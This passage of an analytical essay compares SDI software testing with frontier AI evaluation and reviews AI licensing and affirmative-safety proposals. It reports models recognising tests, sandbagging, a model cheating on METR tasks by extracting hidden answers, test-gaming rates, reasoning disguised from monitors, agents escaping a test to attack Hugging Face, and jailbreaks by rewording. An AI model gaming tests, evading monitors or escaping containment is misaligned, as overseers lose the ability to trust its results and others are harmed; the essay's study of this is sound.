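GAO, now called the Government Accountability Office, examined the effects of the cuts in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Military Times reported in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight, watchdog* (2026) that the number of programs the test office oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some programs had finished testing or been canceled, so the cuts do not explain the whole drop. The remaining staff each had more programs to oversee, often outside their expertise. GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented faults, but it did not identify a case where this had happened.

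In a speech that November, Hegseth defended faster fielding by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Soldiers may be in more danger if they wait years for a weapon than if they get an imperfect one early. But they can often send a faulty radio or vehicle back for repair, while no one could repair a missile shield during a nuclear attack.

By August 2026 the test office had also removed its annual reports from public view, including some that had been available for years. A Pentagon official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to search the reports for American weaknesses. Two members of Congress objected in a letter. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) describes the letter and notes that the law requires the office to publish the reports online.

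## 2023 to 2026: why testing does not settle the safety of frontier models

SDI's programmers would have had to write out their system's behavior line by line. The developers of a frontier AI model instead feed it enormous amounts of text and other data while a training program adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, called parameters, until the model's outputs score well. They then test the model to find out what it can do and how it tends to behave.

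Governments at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England, commissioned a regular review of the evidence about frontier models. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), concluded that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid particular harmful behaviors. It also found that reliable testing before release had become harder over the previous year, partly because more models could distinguish tests from real use.

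### How frontier models compare with SDI

Some of the causes are the same as in 1985, but the developers of frontier models also have opportunities that SDI's builders lacked.

| | SDI battle management software | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Depended on weapons and tactics that the enemy kept secret | Training goals capture only part of what developers want |
| Future inputs | An attack that nobody had ever seen | Requests, files and tool results of almost any kind |
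| Adversaries | Soviet engineers and planners | Users who try to get around the safeguards |
| Change | New Soviet weapons would force new programs | Developers release new models every few months |
| Inspection | People could read the code, but there was too much to check completely | Nobody can reliably explain how the parameters produce an output |
| Experience before full reliance | None | Limited releases, then everyday use |
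| Correction during use | None, because a battle would be over too soon | Possible while the model runs on the developer's computers |
| Harm from one failure | Possibly the loss of many cities | Usually small, but catastrophic in some cases |
| Effect of testing | The program could not tell a simulated attack from a real one | The model may recognize the test and behave differently |

Developers cannot completely specify what a frontier model should do, though for a different reason than in SDI. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a developer who trains a model to predict the next word when the real aim is accurate and helpful answers, which only partly overlaps with prediction. Nobody could write requirements tables like Darlington's for such a system, because the same question about a virus might come from a medical student or from someone planning an attack, and the words alone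 do not determine the right response.

People also keep finding inputs that the developers did not prepare for. Researchers have got past safety training by asking in a language that was rare in the training data, or just by rewording a harmful request in the past tense. Soviet planners would have had one chance to surprise the missile shield, whereas anyone with an account can try thousands of phrasings and learn from each refusal. But the developer can see many of these attempts and respond to them.

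The number of possible conversations multiplies with each turn. If a user had only 100 things to say at each of ten turns, there would be 100 billion billion possible conversations. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, the AI company Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that tests with a single prompt may not reveal how models behave in real situations. A model may refuse a request at first and then comply after the user has reframed it several times.

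Test results become less useful when the tested system changes. This would have been true of SDI too, but frontier models change much faster. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra by November.

### Parnas on artificial intelligence after 1985

In 1985 Parnas distrusted AI programs that followed experts' rules of thumb, because their behavior was hard to predict. He returned to the subject in *The real risks of artificial intelligence* (Parnas, 2017), a magazine article for computing professionals that uses incidents from early AI research as lessons for the present.

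In a letter in *Toward an Equation that Anticipates AI Risks*, a reader summarized two of Parnas's points, that "artificial intelligence" still had no definition and that AI could lead to untrustworthy and potentially dangerous devices. The reader also said Parnas feared that AI would help authoritarian regimes centralize power. But in the slides for a talk in Montreal the next year, *My concerns about artificial intelligence* (Parnas, 2018), Parnas attributed that fear to a Microsoft researcher and wrote, "My concerns are very different." He expected AI techniques to make software-intensive systems "even less trustworthy than they are now", and he complained of unscientific thinking and a lack of engineering discipline in the field.

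Parnas said this years before frontier models came into wide use, so it is a prediction about methods, not a judgment of any current model. His old objection to handwritten rules applies poorly to models that learn from data, but his point about trust applies better. At Darlington, inspectors worked out what each routine did by reading it, but nobody can do this with a model's parameters. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers often cannot trace how a given input leads to an output, and that available methods for explaining models require major simplifying assumptions. Losing the ability to check a program by reading it matters more for a small safety program than for something as large as SDI.

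### How many clean tests would be enough

Testers can still treat a model as a black box and count failures. A run of n trials without a failure supports the claim that the failure rate is at most about 3/n, so testers need about three million such trials to show that a model does some forbidden thing less than once in a million uses.

An AI developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once, whereas Butler and Finelli assumed that few aircraft projects could afford to test more than 10 copies of a system. Even if each trial took an hour, 10,000 copies would finish three million trials in 300 hours, or less than two weeks.

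Checking the results takes more effort. If people spent one minute on each trial, they would need 50,000 hours, about a year's work for 25 people. A developer can have another model score the results instead, but if that model misses half of the failures at random, a clean result supports an upper limit on the failure rate that is twice as high, or about two in a million.

One failure in a million may also be far too many. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. If each made only one request a week, a failure rate of one in a million would produce 700 failures a week. A rate of one in a billion would still produce about 36 a year, and testers would need three billion trials without a failure to support that rate. Whether it is acceptable depends on the kind of failure, since a company could tolerate 36 rude answers a year but perhaps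 not 36 usable recipes for a biological weapon.

All these figures hold only if the trials resemble real use. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer. The warmer models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores were similar to those of the more reliable models. A larger set of the same benchmark questions would not have revealed the difference.

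### Models that recognize the test

When the Heritage Foundation defended simulators, it assumed that a computer cannot distinguish a simulated attack from a real one. Many frontier models can tell a test from real use, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, including ordinary chats and programming sessions. They showed each model the records and asked up to five questions about each one, such as whether the output would go to a user or to someone scoring it. The more answers pointed to a test, the higher the record's score.

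They then calculated how often a randomly chosen test would score higher than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would give 50 percent and perfect recognition 100 percent. The models ranged from 76 to 89 percent, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. They compared models over time from three companies, and each company's newest model did better than its older ones.

Li and colleagues measured how well models can recognize a test when asked directly. A model with this ability may never check whether it is being tested while working, or may check and behave no differently. Which model had produced the record also accounted for about 11 percent of the variation in the scores for real use, so some apparent recognition may reflect a familiar writing style.

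Researchers also look for evaluation awareness in the reasoning a model writes before answering, where it may remark that it is being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the rate of such remarks rose from 20 to 80 percent over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1 percent of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, according to the trade publication Forkast. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. These results come from different tests, so they do not form a single trend. Counting written remarks can also miss a model that recognizes a test without mentioning it.

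It is less clear how much recognizing a test changes what models do. *SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests for models that control robots, found that models suspected a test in 19 percent of hazardous tasks with a single exchange. The share fell to 6 percent when the model saw the result of each action before choosing the next. For one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 24 percent of the episodes in which it suspected a test were unsafe, compared with 39 percent of the others. But suspicion did not consistently lead to caution. In one episode, a model reasoned that refusing might be the "correct" behavior in a simulated test, decided that the test probably called for it to pour, and poured.

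*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) also found that models refused more often when they wrote that someone was testing them. This kind of evidence cannot show whether suspecting a test caused the refusals, because an obviously dangerous request could make a model both suspect a test and refuse.

Experiments that change the reasoning itself are more informative, but their results conflict. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites Schoen and colleagues, who found that inserting or removing thoughts about a test changed how often models acted covertly, and Knecht and colleagues, who found at most small effects on the answers of several models with publicly available parameters. The result may depend on the model and the task. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers eight experiments on 37 open models, warns against safety claims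 that do not specify which kind of awareness the tests measured.

Clean trials would be weaker evidence of safety even if a model recognized only some of the tests. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 90 percent of them. Only 300,000 of three million clean trials would then be informative, and they would support an upper limit on the failure rate of one in 100,000 instead of one in a million. If the model recognized every test, the trials would provide no evidence about real use. Testers cannot confidently correct for this because they do not know which tests the model recognized.

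*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to judge whether a frontier model was misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its developers did not intend. The model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

Anthropic has made its tests more realistic by building scenarios from real internal records and supporting them with realistic computer systems, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. But the company acknowledges that its measures of evaluation awareness are imperfect, and that models may recognize tests more often than researchers believe. It also warns of "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does worse on a test of dangerous abilities. A poor score might then mean either that the model lacks the ability or that it is hiding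 it.

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that a simple classifier could use this activity to distinguish test prompts from real ones in each of six models. Other researchers have altered the activity to make a model act as if it were in use. These methods are promising because they do not require the model to report honestly on itself. But outside testers usually cannot apply them to the leading commercial models, whose parameters are secret, and suppressing one sign that a model recognizes a test may leave others in place.

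### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

A model can also make a measurement unreliable without hiding anything. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon" on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need.

METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR defined cheating as any attempt to exploit a bug in the test or use a forbidden strategy. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

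The result depended on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tests |

Each way of scoring the cheating attempts has a drawback. Counting them as failures can understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to complete the tasks honestly. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. Counting them as successes gives credit for finding a flaw in the test, which is a real skill but not the one METR wanted to measure. METR did not consider any of the three resulting figures robust.

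METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That conclusion may well be right, but most of the support for it came from outside the test. Similarly, in Littlewood and Strigini's example, nearly all the confidence in the software had to exist before testing. OpenAI supplied some of the outside support and had the legal right to block conclusions based on nonpublic information, although METR says the company's review changed none of its conclusions. METR also warns readers not to treat the work as formal oversight.

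The model's visible misbehavior somewhat reassured METR. It reasoned that if OpenAI's monitoring caught cheating and attempts to conceal it, the monitoring would probably also catch something worse. METR added that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. It said tests before release could not rule this out without deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

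A later result shows why a good score is hard to interpret. The security company Gray Swan found that GPT-6.2 Astra gamed its tests at a rate of 0.8 percent across 25 scenarios, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 4.1 percent, Grok 4.7 scored 50.9 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8 percent. We can't tell from the scores alone whether OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models to cheat less, which is the most natural reading, or whether the models had become better at concealing it, as METR worried.

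### Experience that SDI could not have

The best reply to these arguments is that developers need not rely on tests before release. They can release a model to a few users, watch what happens, correct the faults and then release it to more. Parnas said SDI could never have this kind of history of use. Real use also avoids the problem of evaluation awareness, since there is no test for the model to recognize.

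Anthropic took this approach in April 2026 with Claude Mythos, a model that could find unknown security flaws in widely used software. Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Mythos* that the company at first released the model only to cybersecurity firms, so they could repair important programs before attackers had similar tools. He admits he was taking Anthropic's word for the danger, though he thought its public demonstrations made the claim credible.

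The stages can also be very short. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of customers on 3 September 2026 and planned to offer it more widely "over the coming days" (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*). OpenAI also added an earlier stage by requiring the model to pass an alignment evaluation before its own staff could use it.

Staged release depends on someone noticing the failures. OpenAI says in its system card for GPT-6 Astra, the document that describes the model's tests and safeguards, that it monitors all external use in which the model operates tools. It also says Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Bensinger reports that Astra is more likely to disguise its reasoning, though it cannot yet do so consistently on complicated problems. According to Forkast, monitors that look only at the model's actions did better with Astra than with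 its predecessor. The main effect is therefore a lower chance of catching a harmful plan before the model acts on it.

The first users may also differ from later ones. A trial among cybersecurity firms shows how useful a model is to defenders, but it leaves out the criminals whose behavior the developer most needs to predict. Their exclusion is a good reason to choose such firms for a dangerous model, but it also makes a lack of misuse during the trial weak evidence about a public release.

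Bengio and colleagues note that repairing a model after release can disrupt the businesses that rely on it, and that existing measures have limited effect. A few models support applications in health care, finance and many other fields, so one fault can appear in all of them at once, much as a single decoy might have fooled every battle group in orbit.

### Harms that are rare, delayed or irreversible

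Early use is too limited to reveal rare harms before a model spreads. Suppose 10,000 early users each make 100 requests without a serious failure. This supports a failure rate below about three in a million. If the developer then opens the model to 100 million people who use it equally often, there could still be up to about 30,000 serious failures.

Even if a developer expands use in smaller steps, a stage with as many uses as all the failure-free use before it has only an even chance of passing without a failure, by Littlewood and Strigini's formula, and a larger stage has a lower chance. The developer should therefore expect to discover new failures as it expands. This is tolerable when the failure is a mistaken tax form, which the user can correct and the developer can learn from.

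Delayed harms may not appear until many more people have been exposed. A model might write a subtle security flaw into a program, and criminals might exploit the flaw six months later. If the number of users doubled every month, 64 times as many people would be using the model by then. Some effects could take years to detect. Bengio and colleagues mention the habits and skills that children develop through early use of AI, where a short adjustment is hard to distinguish from a lasting change. A trial of a few days, or even a few months, would show little about such flaws or effects.

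When harm is irreversible, the first observed failure may already be the catastrophe. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, withdrawing the model the same afternoon would not stop the disease. Frontier AI most closely resembles SDI in this respect. Serious harm can also occur before a model is released. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a supposedly secure test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

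Limited use can still give warning of such harms. An agent that breaks into a company's computers may reveal the same weakness that would let a later one do much greater damage. But these warnings help only if milder incidents come before the catastrophe and the developer notices them and acts in time.

In 2025 several AI companies released new models with additional safeguards after pre-release tests could not rule out that the models might help novices develop biological weapons, Bengio and colleagues report. The companies no longer had to show that the models lacked this ability, but they depended on the safeguards to keep people from using it. By releasing a model in stages, a developer can test such safeguards against ordinary misuse and tighten them while it controls access. A developer that publishes a model's parameters gives up that control because it cannot recall copies that others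 have downloaded and altered.

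## 2023 to 2024: proposals to license AI and require affirmative safety

In 2023 an American company could release a new AI model without anyone's permission, even if nobody could tell whether the model was safe. Licensing would reverse this default, because it forbids an activity until an authority approves it. A government can license a company, as it does a bank, or approve one product at a time, as it does a drug.

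Governments could instead let companies release what they like and make them pay for any harm. An opinion piece in Common Dreams, *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, argues that this would not be enough for the worst cases. Insurance, bonds and compensation funds work only if somebody can pay for the damage afterward, and nobody could pay for a catastrophe. This argument supports licensing only for models that might cause a catastrophe.

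### Altman's request to the Senate

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for licensing when he testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. According to Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, he wanted a new agency that would license any development effort above a certain level of capability and could revoke the license. A model would have to pass specific tests before release, such as one for whether it could copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Independent auditors would also check that it met the agency's standards.

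Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the threshold for requiring a license should be. Altman said the easiest measure was the amount of computing power that went into a model, although the threshold would have to move as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on capabilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. These are closer to what people worry about, but a company often cannot be sure what a model can do until it has trained and tested it, which is too late for a license to train. An agency could apply a computing threshold before training starts, because the company knows how much computing power it plans to use.

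Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified with Altman, wanted a review closer to the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses for drugs. A company would have to present a safety case and persuade outside scientists that its model's benefits outweighed the harms. This would demand more than the tests Altman proposed, because a model could pass every test on an agency's list and still be dangerous in a way the list did not cover.

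IBM's Christina Montgomery opposed a new agency. She wanted existing regulators to set rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that this would work for general-purpose models, since the same tool can write a joke or help someone commit election fraud. She also could not picture a licensing scheme broad enough for such a technology. Several other senators, including Lindsey Graham and Richard Durbin, supported a federal AI agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

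Altman's request also raised the suspicion that licenses would protect incumbents. OpenAI could afford the lawyers and testers to satisfy an agency, while a new rival might not. Altman wanted to exempt startups, individual researchers and open-source developers whose models were below the threshold. That would help small companies while they stayed small, but they would face the full cost just as they began to compete with OpenAI. The objection is a good reason to keep the requirements short and help new companies meet them, but a weaker reason to exempt a small company's model that could help someone start an epidemic.

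Two years later, Altman's emphasis had changed. Fortune (2025) reports that he told senators American AI must not be "slowed down" by ill-considered regulation. This position is compatible with his earlier one but much less specific about what a company should have to prove.

### The Blumenthal and Hawley framework

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, who had led the hearing, announced an outline for a law on 8 September 2023. Inside Privacy reports that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year. The outline was still only a proposal a year later.

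The *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), reproduced in AGORA, would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they developed "sophisticated" general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get a license, a company would have to register information about its models and maintain programs for managing risk, testing before release, governing its data and reporting harmful incidents. The oversight body could audit applicants, and its staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules. People harmed by AI could also sue the companies.

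The outline gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, as an example of a model it would cover. Altman had told Hirono that he wanted licensing only for models much more powerful than existing ones. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, pointed out that the government would need clear definitions before it could license AI developers, but the outline did not define "sophisticated".

The framework also did not say which test results should stop a release. A company needed a testing program, but it could apparently release a model after ambiguous results unless the oversight body added stricter conditions. The framework therefore imposed a burden of production but did not clearly settle who would lose if the evidence left doubt.

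### Separate licenses for training and release

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) had set out a more detailed scheme that July. Its 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though they did not necessarily endorse every claim. They considered requiring a license to release a frontier model widely, and possibly another to develop one, but did not choose an agency to grant the licenses.

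To get and keep a deployment license, a developer would have to show that it complied with safety standards. The developer would assess whether the model had dangerous capabilities and how reliably it did what its users and developer intended. Outside experts would need enough access, time and money to check this work. A capability would count as dangerous only if it made the risk of harm significantly higher than it would be without the model.

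A development license would apply earlier. The developer might have to protect its models from theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each new training run. Anderljung and colleagues gave two reasons for starting at this stage, that people can steal or leak a model before its release and that companies often use models internally first. When Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted the parameters online within a week. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents began inside a test.

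Controlling research in this way has precedents. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate to fly, and most people who possess certain dangerous germs or toxins must register with the US government and accept inspections. But a model's dangers may be unknown before training, whereas an inspector can see that a laboratory holds anthrax. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) finds it practical in principle to make companies evaluate internal models before using them to build successors, but he asks who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model was safe enough. Lorica is generally cautious about new regulation, but supporters of a development license would also have to answer these questions.

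Anderljung and colleagues sorted models into four groups according to their assessed risk:

- If an assessment found severe risk incredibly unlikely, frontier AI rules would add no restrictions on release.
- If testers found no severe risk but remained notably uncertain, the developer could release the model with careful monitoring and limits on who received its parameters.
- If some uses were severely dangerous but others were safe, the developer would need strong safeguards against the dangerous uses.
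- If a severe risk remained that the developer could not reduce with enough confidence, it would not release the model.

For uncertain cases, they suggested a monitoring period of perhaps 12 months. If no clear evidence of severe risk appeared in that time, the model could be treated as posing none. Critics would then effectively carry the burden of proof, because the model would stay in use unless somebody found a danger. If testers had already found one, the developer would have to show that its safeguards worked. A license can therefore leave much of the burden on critics, depending on its conditions.

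The authors thought licensing was justified only for the most dangerous AI activities, and that it might be too burdensome for the models of 2023. They worried that early rules would become fixed before anyone understood the technology, and that the cost of compliance would entrench incumbents. They suggested that governments help smaller companies with that cost.

### Who could judge an application

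A regulator with too little expertise may come to depend on the companies it regulates. At the 2023 hearing, Senator John Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer his own proposed rules. Altman said he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people.

Anderljung and colleagues recommended waiting periods before regulators could work for the companies they had overseen. This would reduce conflicts of interest, but it might make a regulator's job less attractive to experts. Hatheway writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026) that most researchers capable of evaluating frontier models work for the companies that build them, and that nearly 70 percent of people with new AI doctorates go directly into the private sector.

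Putting the burden of proof on developers reduces this problem. At Darlington the builders did most of the work, and an AI regulator could likewise reject an application that left an important question open, without doing the research itself. But its staff would need to know enough to notice what was missing, which is much harder with a frontier model than with a program they can read.

The heads of AI companies have proposed different bodies to judge whether a model can be released. In June 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for mandatory tests and government power to block or reverse releases, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration (Turan, 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred a standards body funded by the companies but with a mostly independent board. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking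 the world* reports that companies would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Passing the review could later become a condition of release in the United States. Industry money would help the body hire experts, but the body would also depend on the companies it judged.

### The comparison with drug approval

Supporters of licensing often cite American drug law, which shows what changing the default can do. Under a 1938 law, a company had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but it could usually sell the drug after 60 days if the FDA had not objected. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already in use abroad. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept it off the market by repeatedly returning the application as incomplete. The drug turned out to have caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries.

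In 1962 Congress changed the law so that a company could sell a drug only after the FDA approved it. Previously, a company could begin selling if the agency failed to object in time. The company now also had to show through well-controlled studies that the drug worked. Kelsey had stopped thalidomide by finding gaps in the application, and under the new law future reviewers could do the same without racing a deadline.

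Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning AI researcher, proposed an FDA-style system for AI in October 2026 (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*). A drug company has to convince the FDA before it can sell a drug, and Hinton said this process costs about a billion dollars. He thought AI companies should face at least that requirement (IT之家, 2026, *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制*). A company that trains frontier models could probably pay that much, but many smaller competitors could not.

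The comparison with drug approval shows who could carry the burden of proof and what the default could be, but it is less helpful about the evidence. A drug company tests one substance for a stated disease, usually against a placebo or an existing treatment. Users can ask a general-purpose model for almost anything, and researchers cannot run a controlled trial that compares a world with the model to one without it. Unlike a drug, a model can also change after approval and may be able to recognize that it is being tested.

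Patients who take a new drug accept a risk in the hope of a benefit, and they can make that choice with their doctors. If a model helps someone start an epidemic, most of the victims may never have used it. An AI regulator could not leave the choice to users and would have to decide how much risk to impose on these people.

Even drug trials do not rule out rare harms. If 3,000 people take a drug and none suffers liver failure, the company can say with 95 percent confidence only that the drug causes it in fewer than about one in 1,000 patients. The FDA can approve drugs on such evidence because doctors watch for rarer harms, and the agency can add warnings or have a drug withdrawn. That works when harm comes to one patient at a time, but an AI catastrophe could affect millions before anyone could respond, so the regulator would need stronger evidence than the FDA usually gets.

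The FDA's critics have long complained that people suffer or die while useful drugs await approval. AI licensing could do similar harm if it delayed a model that would have sped up medical research. The delay is easier to accept when an older model can already do most of the same work.

### Affirmative safety

A licensing law still needs a standard of proof. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposed that before developing or deploying high-risk AI, developers should have to present positive evidence that they were keeping certain risks below limits set by regulators. It would not be enough for them to say that nobody had found a danger.

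Wasil and colleagues contrasted this with the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that develops technical standards. NIST's framework is voluntary and sets no acceptable level of risk, but under it, developers should stop when a system presents an unacceptable risk, such as a catastrophic one. They strongly agreed with that principle, but wanted a regulator to examine the evidence and enforce the principle.

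The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose testers spend a month trying to get a new model to help with a biological weapon. It gives them some useful answers, but they cannot agree whether these would be enough for a novice to build one. If a rule restricts only models known to be dangerous, the company can release this one. Under affirmative safety, the company has to wait until it can show that the risk is low enough, either with better tests or with safeguards strong enough that it matters less whether the model could help a novice.

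A rule based on known dangers costs less than requiring affirmative safety and holds back fewer harmless models. But it gives a company less reason to look hard for problems, since finding one could delay the release. Affirmative safety gives the company a reason to investigate, although the company may still prefer tests it expects to pass.

### Listing the risks and setting limits

Under the proposal, regulators would first list the kinds of catastrophe they wanted to prevent, and then choose a risk threshold for each, the highest probability they would accept. Wasil and colleagues offered these examples:

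| Example threshold | Risks from AI |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | An unprecedented concentration of power; an unexpected economic shock |
| 1 in 10,000 | A widespread, significant increase in discrimination; misinformation that seriously threatens national security or democracy |
| 1 in 100,000 | Biological weapons; major cyberattacks; other serious threats to national security; systems that escape human control |

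They presented the figures only as illustrations and did not say whether each one applied to a year, a model or a developer's whole lifetime. A real rule would have to specify this. If each developer had to keep a given risk below one in 10,000 a year, ten developers could together create a risk of almost one in 1,000 a year. Over 20 years, the total risk would be about 2 percent.

If all eight limits in the table were annual and applied to each developer separately, a developer that only just met them could have about a one in 450 chance of causing at least one of these events each year. Nearly all of that chance comes from the two risks with the loosest limits. Descriptions such as "unprecedented concentration of power" are also too vague for a regulator to say with confidence whether the event has happened, let alone how likely it is.

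Wasil and colleagues note that a nuclear reactor design must be shown to have an expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. Engineers estimate this from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, and the ways those failures could combine. The world's power reactors have run for a combined total of roughly 20,000 years, so people can compare the estimates with actual accidents. AI developers have no such record against which to check estimates of catastrophic risk.

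Calculation cannot determine how much risk is acceptable. If a catastrophe would kill a million people, a one in 10,000 chance of it each year means an average of 100 deaths a year. Whether that is too many depends partly on how much the model benefits people and on whether the people at risk had any say. Wasil and colleagues proposed that regulators decide, which would at least keep companies from setting their own limits.

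### Technical and operational evidence

Wasil and colleagues described three kinds of technical evidence. Behavioral evidence comes from a model's outputs. It is more convincing when testers use many different, realistic inputs and when some testers try to make the model fail.

In one behavioral test, called sandwiching, a novice trains a model to do a task by giving it feedback. An expert then checks whether the model learned to do the task correctly or only to give answers that would satisfy a novice. The test simulates a future in which models know more than the people supervising them.

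Cognitive evidence comes from inside the model. Suppose researchers train two models that behave identically in a set of tests, but one would ignore its instructions whenever it concluded that nobody was watching. A developer could show that it can tell the two apart from their internal activity alone. Regulators could also ask developers to predict what a model would do in new situations.

Developmental evidence comes from how a developer builds a system. Ideally, the design would come with a mathematical proof that the system would stay within certain limits. Wasil and colleagues accepted that such a method might be slower and more expensive than current ones, so governments might have to require it for the most capable systems.

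Much of this evidence did not exist in 2024. Wasil and colleagues knew of no findings about the internal workings of models that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument, and of few formal guarantees for frontier systems. Their proposal, applied strictly, would have stopped the development of any model that clearly had the potential to cause a catastrophe. Some supporters would welcome that result. But a government that imposes a requirement it knows no developer can meet is in effect choosing a ban, and should defend it openly.

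Operational evidence is about the company. The developer might have to show that its models would be hard to steal, that it had an emergency plan, and that staff could raise safety concerns and expect managers to act on them. Inspectors could interview staff and review past decisions, as international teams already do at nuclear plants. Such evidence is easier to collect, but even a well-run company can build a system it does not understand.

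### A worked example

Suppose a regulator requires the probability of a certain catastrophe to stay below one in 10,000 a year. The catastrophe is a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people and that the attackers could not have carried out without the developer's model. The developer divides the route to this event into steps. All the figures below are invented:

| Step | Estimate | Main evidence |
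|---|---|---|
| Groups seriously try to use the model for an attack | 2 a year | Intelligence reports, expert judgment |
| A group gets past the safeguards | 1 in 100 | Attempts by hired testers |
| The model's help then gives it a weapon it could not otherwise have made | 1 in 50 | Trials using harmless substitute tasks |
| The attack kills at least 1,000 people | 1 in 10 | Past attacks, expert judgment |

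Multiplying the four figures gives a risk of one in 25,000 a year. The developer also has to consider theft, since someone who steals the model can remove its safeguards. If the chance of theft is one in 200 a year and the other estimates stay the same, theft adds a risk of one in 50,000. The total is about one in 17,000, which is below the limit.

Testing can support part of this result. If 300 independent and realistic attempts to get past the safeguards all fail, the developer can say with 95 percent confidence that no more than about one in 100 would succeed. To support a figure of one in 50, the trials of the model's usefulness would need about 150 groups, all of which failed. The groups should include skilled people, because a group that can beat the safeguards is probably more capable than an average group of novices.

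The other figures rest mainly on judgment. Nobody can test a model to find out how many terrorists will try to use it. If the true number of groups is 20 a year instead of two, the risk rises to about one in 1,700, nearly six times the limit. The chance of theft is also hard to estimate, because the most capable thieves are governments that hide their methods.

The developer may also have missed a route to catastrophe. If there is a one in 100 chance that it has overlooked one that carries a one in 20 risk of catastrophe each year, that possibility alone adds one in 2,000 to the annual risk, which is five times the limit. SDI's designers could likewise have overlooked an enemy tactic.

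A developer estimating the risk of losing control over an AI system would have even less to measure and would rely almost entirely on expert judgment. There are no past cases of such a catastrophe to study, and a model that can detect when it is being tested may behave differently in real use.

### If nobody can measure the probability

Critics can fairly object that a figure such as one in 17,000 is far more exact than the evidence supports. But under affirmative safety, a developer that says nobody can measure the risk admits it cannot meet the standard.

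A regulator would still have to decide how much expert judgment to accept. If it accepts too much, a developer can pass by hiring optimistic experts. The regulator could cap the credit it gives to estimates that no test supports, much as British nuclear guidelines capped claims about safety software, or it could require the total to stay well below the limit. Even if the total can't be trusted, the steps show which estimates matter most. In the example, the developer would learn more by studying likely attackers than by running another thousand tests of its safeguards.

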